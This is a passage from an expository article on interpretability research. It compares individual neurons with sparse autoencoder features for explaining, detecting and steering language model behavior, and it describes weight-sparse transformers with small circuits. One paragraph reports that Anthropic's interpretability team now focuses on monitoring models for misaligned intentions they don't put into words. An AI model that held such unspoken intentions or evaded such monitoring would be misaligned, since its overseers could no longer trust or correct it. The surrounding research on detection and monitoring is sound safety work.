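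An autoencoder may also find readable features that the model never learned. To test this, Heap, Lawson and others trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and had a language model describe and score the features (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, 2025). The scores were similar to those for trained models. Text has structure of its own, and a random network preserves some of it, so a feature can respond to one word or a few similar words without the model having learned anything.

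This makes readability alone poor evidence that training produced a trained model's features, though it doesn't make those features meaningless. The same control should apply to neurons, since a neuron with random weights will also respond more to some words than to others. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a baseline, but these can't replace the control, because a random direction in a trained model still picks up structure the model has learned.

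### Neurons or features

Cammarata's more general objection to autoencoders is that they approximate the network as it would look if its concepts were separated, and researchers then study the approximation instead of the network. He accepts that there might be no alternative if networks mixed concepts arbitrarily, but he doesn't think they do. His case for neurons therefore depends on his view of superposition. Someone who thinks superposition is common could accept all the drawbacks of autoencoders and still prefer them to neurons.

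Arora and colleagues' result doesn't depend on what causes polysemantic neurons. On the verb task, circuits of neurons were as small and as faithful as circuits of autoencoder features. The researchers let a circuit include the reconstruction error as an extra unit, which made the comparison fair to the autoencoders in that respect. But they compared the size of the circuits, and an equally small circuit of features could still be easier to interpret. The task is also a simple choice between two words, which may not need the finer distinctions that a larger dictionary provides.

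Learned features have had clear successes elsewhere. The vision transformer discussed earlier was far more accurate on images generated for autoencoder features than on images generated for neurons, although a convolutional network did better with its neurons. Arora and colleagues point out that recent work on circuits usually hasn't included MLP neurons as a baseline, so nobody knows how much of its success was due to the learned features. For now, the most reasonable approach is to test both neurons and learned features on the model and behavior in question.

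### Comparison with trained detectors and steering vectors

For some practical purposes, a unit can be useful without being a natural part of the model. To test detection and steering, Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on their top examples, automated descriptions and the words their outputs promote. This requires no labeled examples or training, yet the neurons matched trained methods at steering and usually fell short of trained classifiers only at detecting harmful text.

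So a researcher who has labeled examples of the harmful text should probably train a classifier. Neurons are more useful when there are no labels, such as when nobody has seen the behavior before. A neuron can also explain a detection because it comes with a description, whereas a trained classifier gives only a score.

Autoencoder features fall similarly between these two. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, compared classifiers for text about biological weapons. Classifiers using feature values were competitive with those using the model's raw activations and had advantages in a few situations, but they made the system considerably more complicated. The post recommends raw activations as a strong baseline where performance matters most.

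Features have done worse at steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with prompting, fine-tuning and several other ways of changing a model's internal state, and even simple baselines outperformed the autoencoders. The neurons in Shone and Dunlap's study did better against trained methods, but the two studies used different tests, so we can't conclude that neurons steer better than features.

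Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models down into interpretable components, but over the past year has shifted toward research likely to help with safety now or within 18 months. This includes monitoring models for misaligned intentions that they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. He explains the shift by what safety work needs, not by whether neurons or features are the better components.

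### Training models to have small circuits

Researchers can also change the model so that its circuits are small to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and others at OpenAI trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, about 999 out of every 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which directly addresses the problem of the 100,000 arrows.

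To find a weight-sparse model's circuit for a task, the researchers removed as many units as they could, replacing each unit's activation with its average, while keeping the model's error on the task below a fixed limit. Averaged over a set of simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It prepares for this mainly with two MLP neurons in the first layer. One responds to any quotation mark, and the other activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find where the quotation began and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. Gao, Rajaram and others could draw the full circuit and explain every connection in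 it.

In this case we can fairly say that the model wrote a double mark because of the second neuron, since the researchers know both what the neuron responds to and how the rest of the circuit uses it. But the tasks are simple, and a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same ability. The researchers also struggled to scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They have preliminary results on linking a weight-sparse model to an ordinary one, which would be necessary to explain the decisions of models that people already use.
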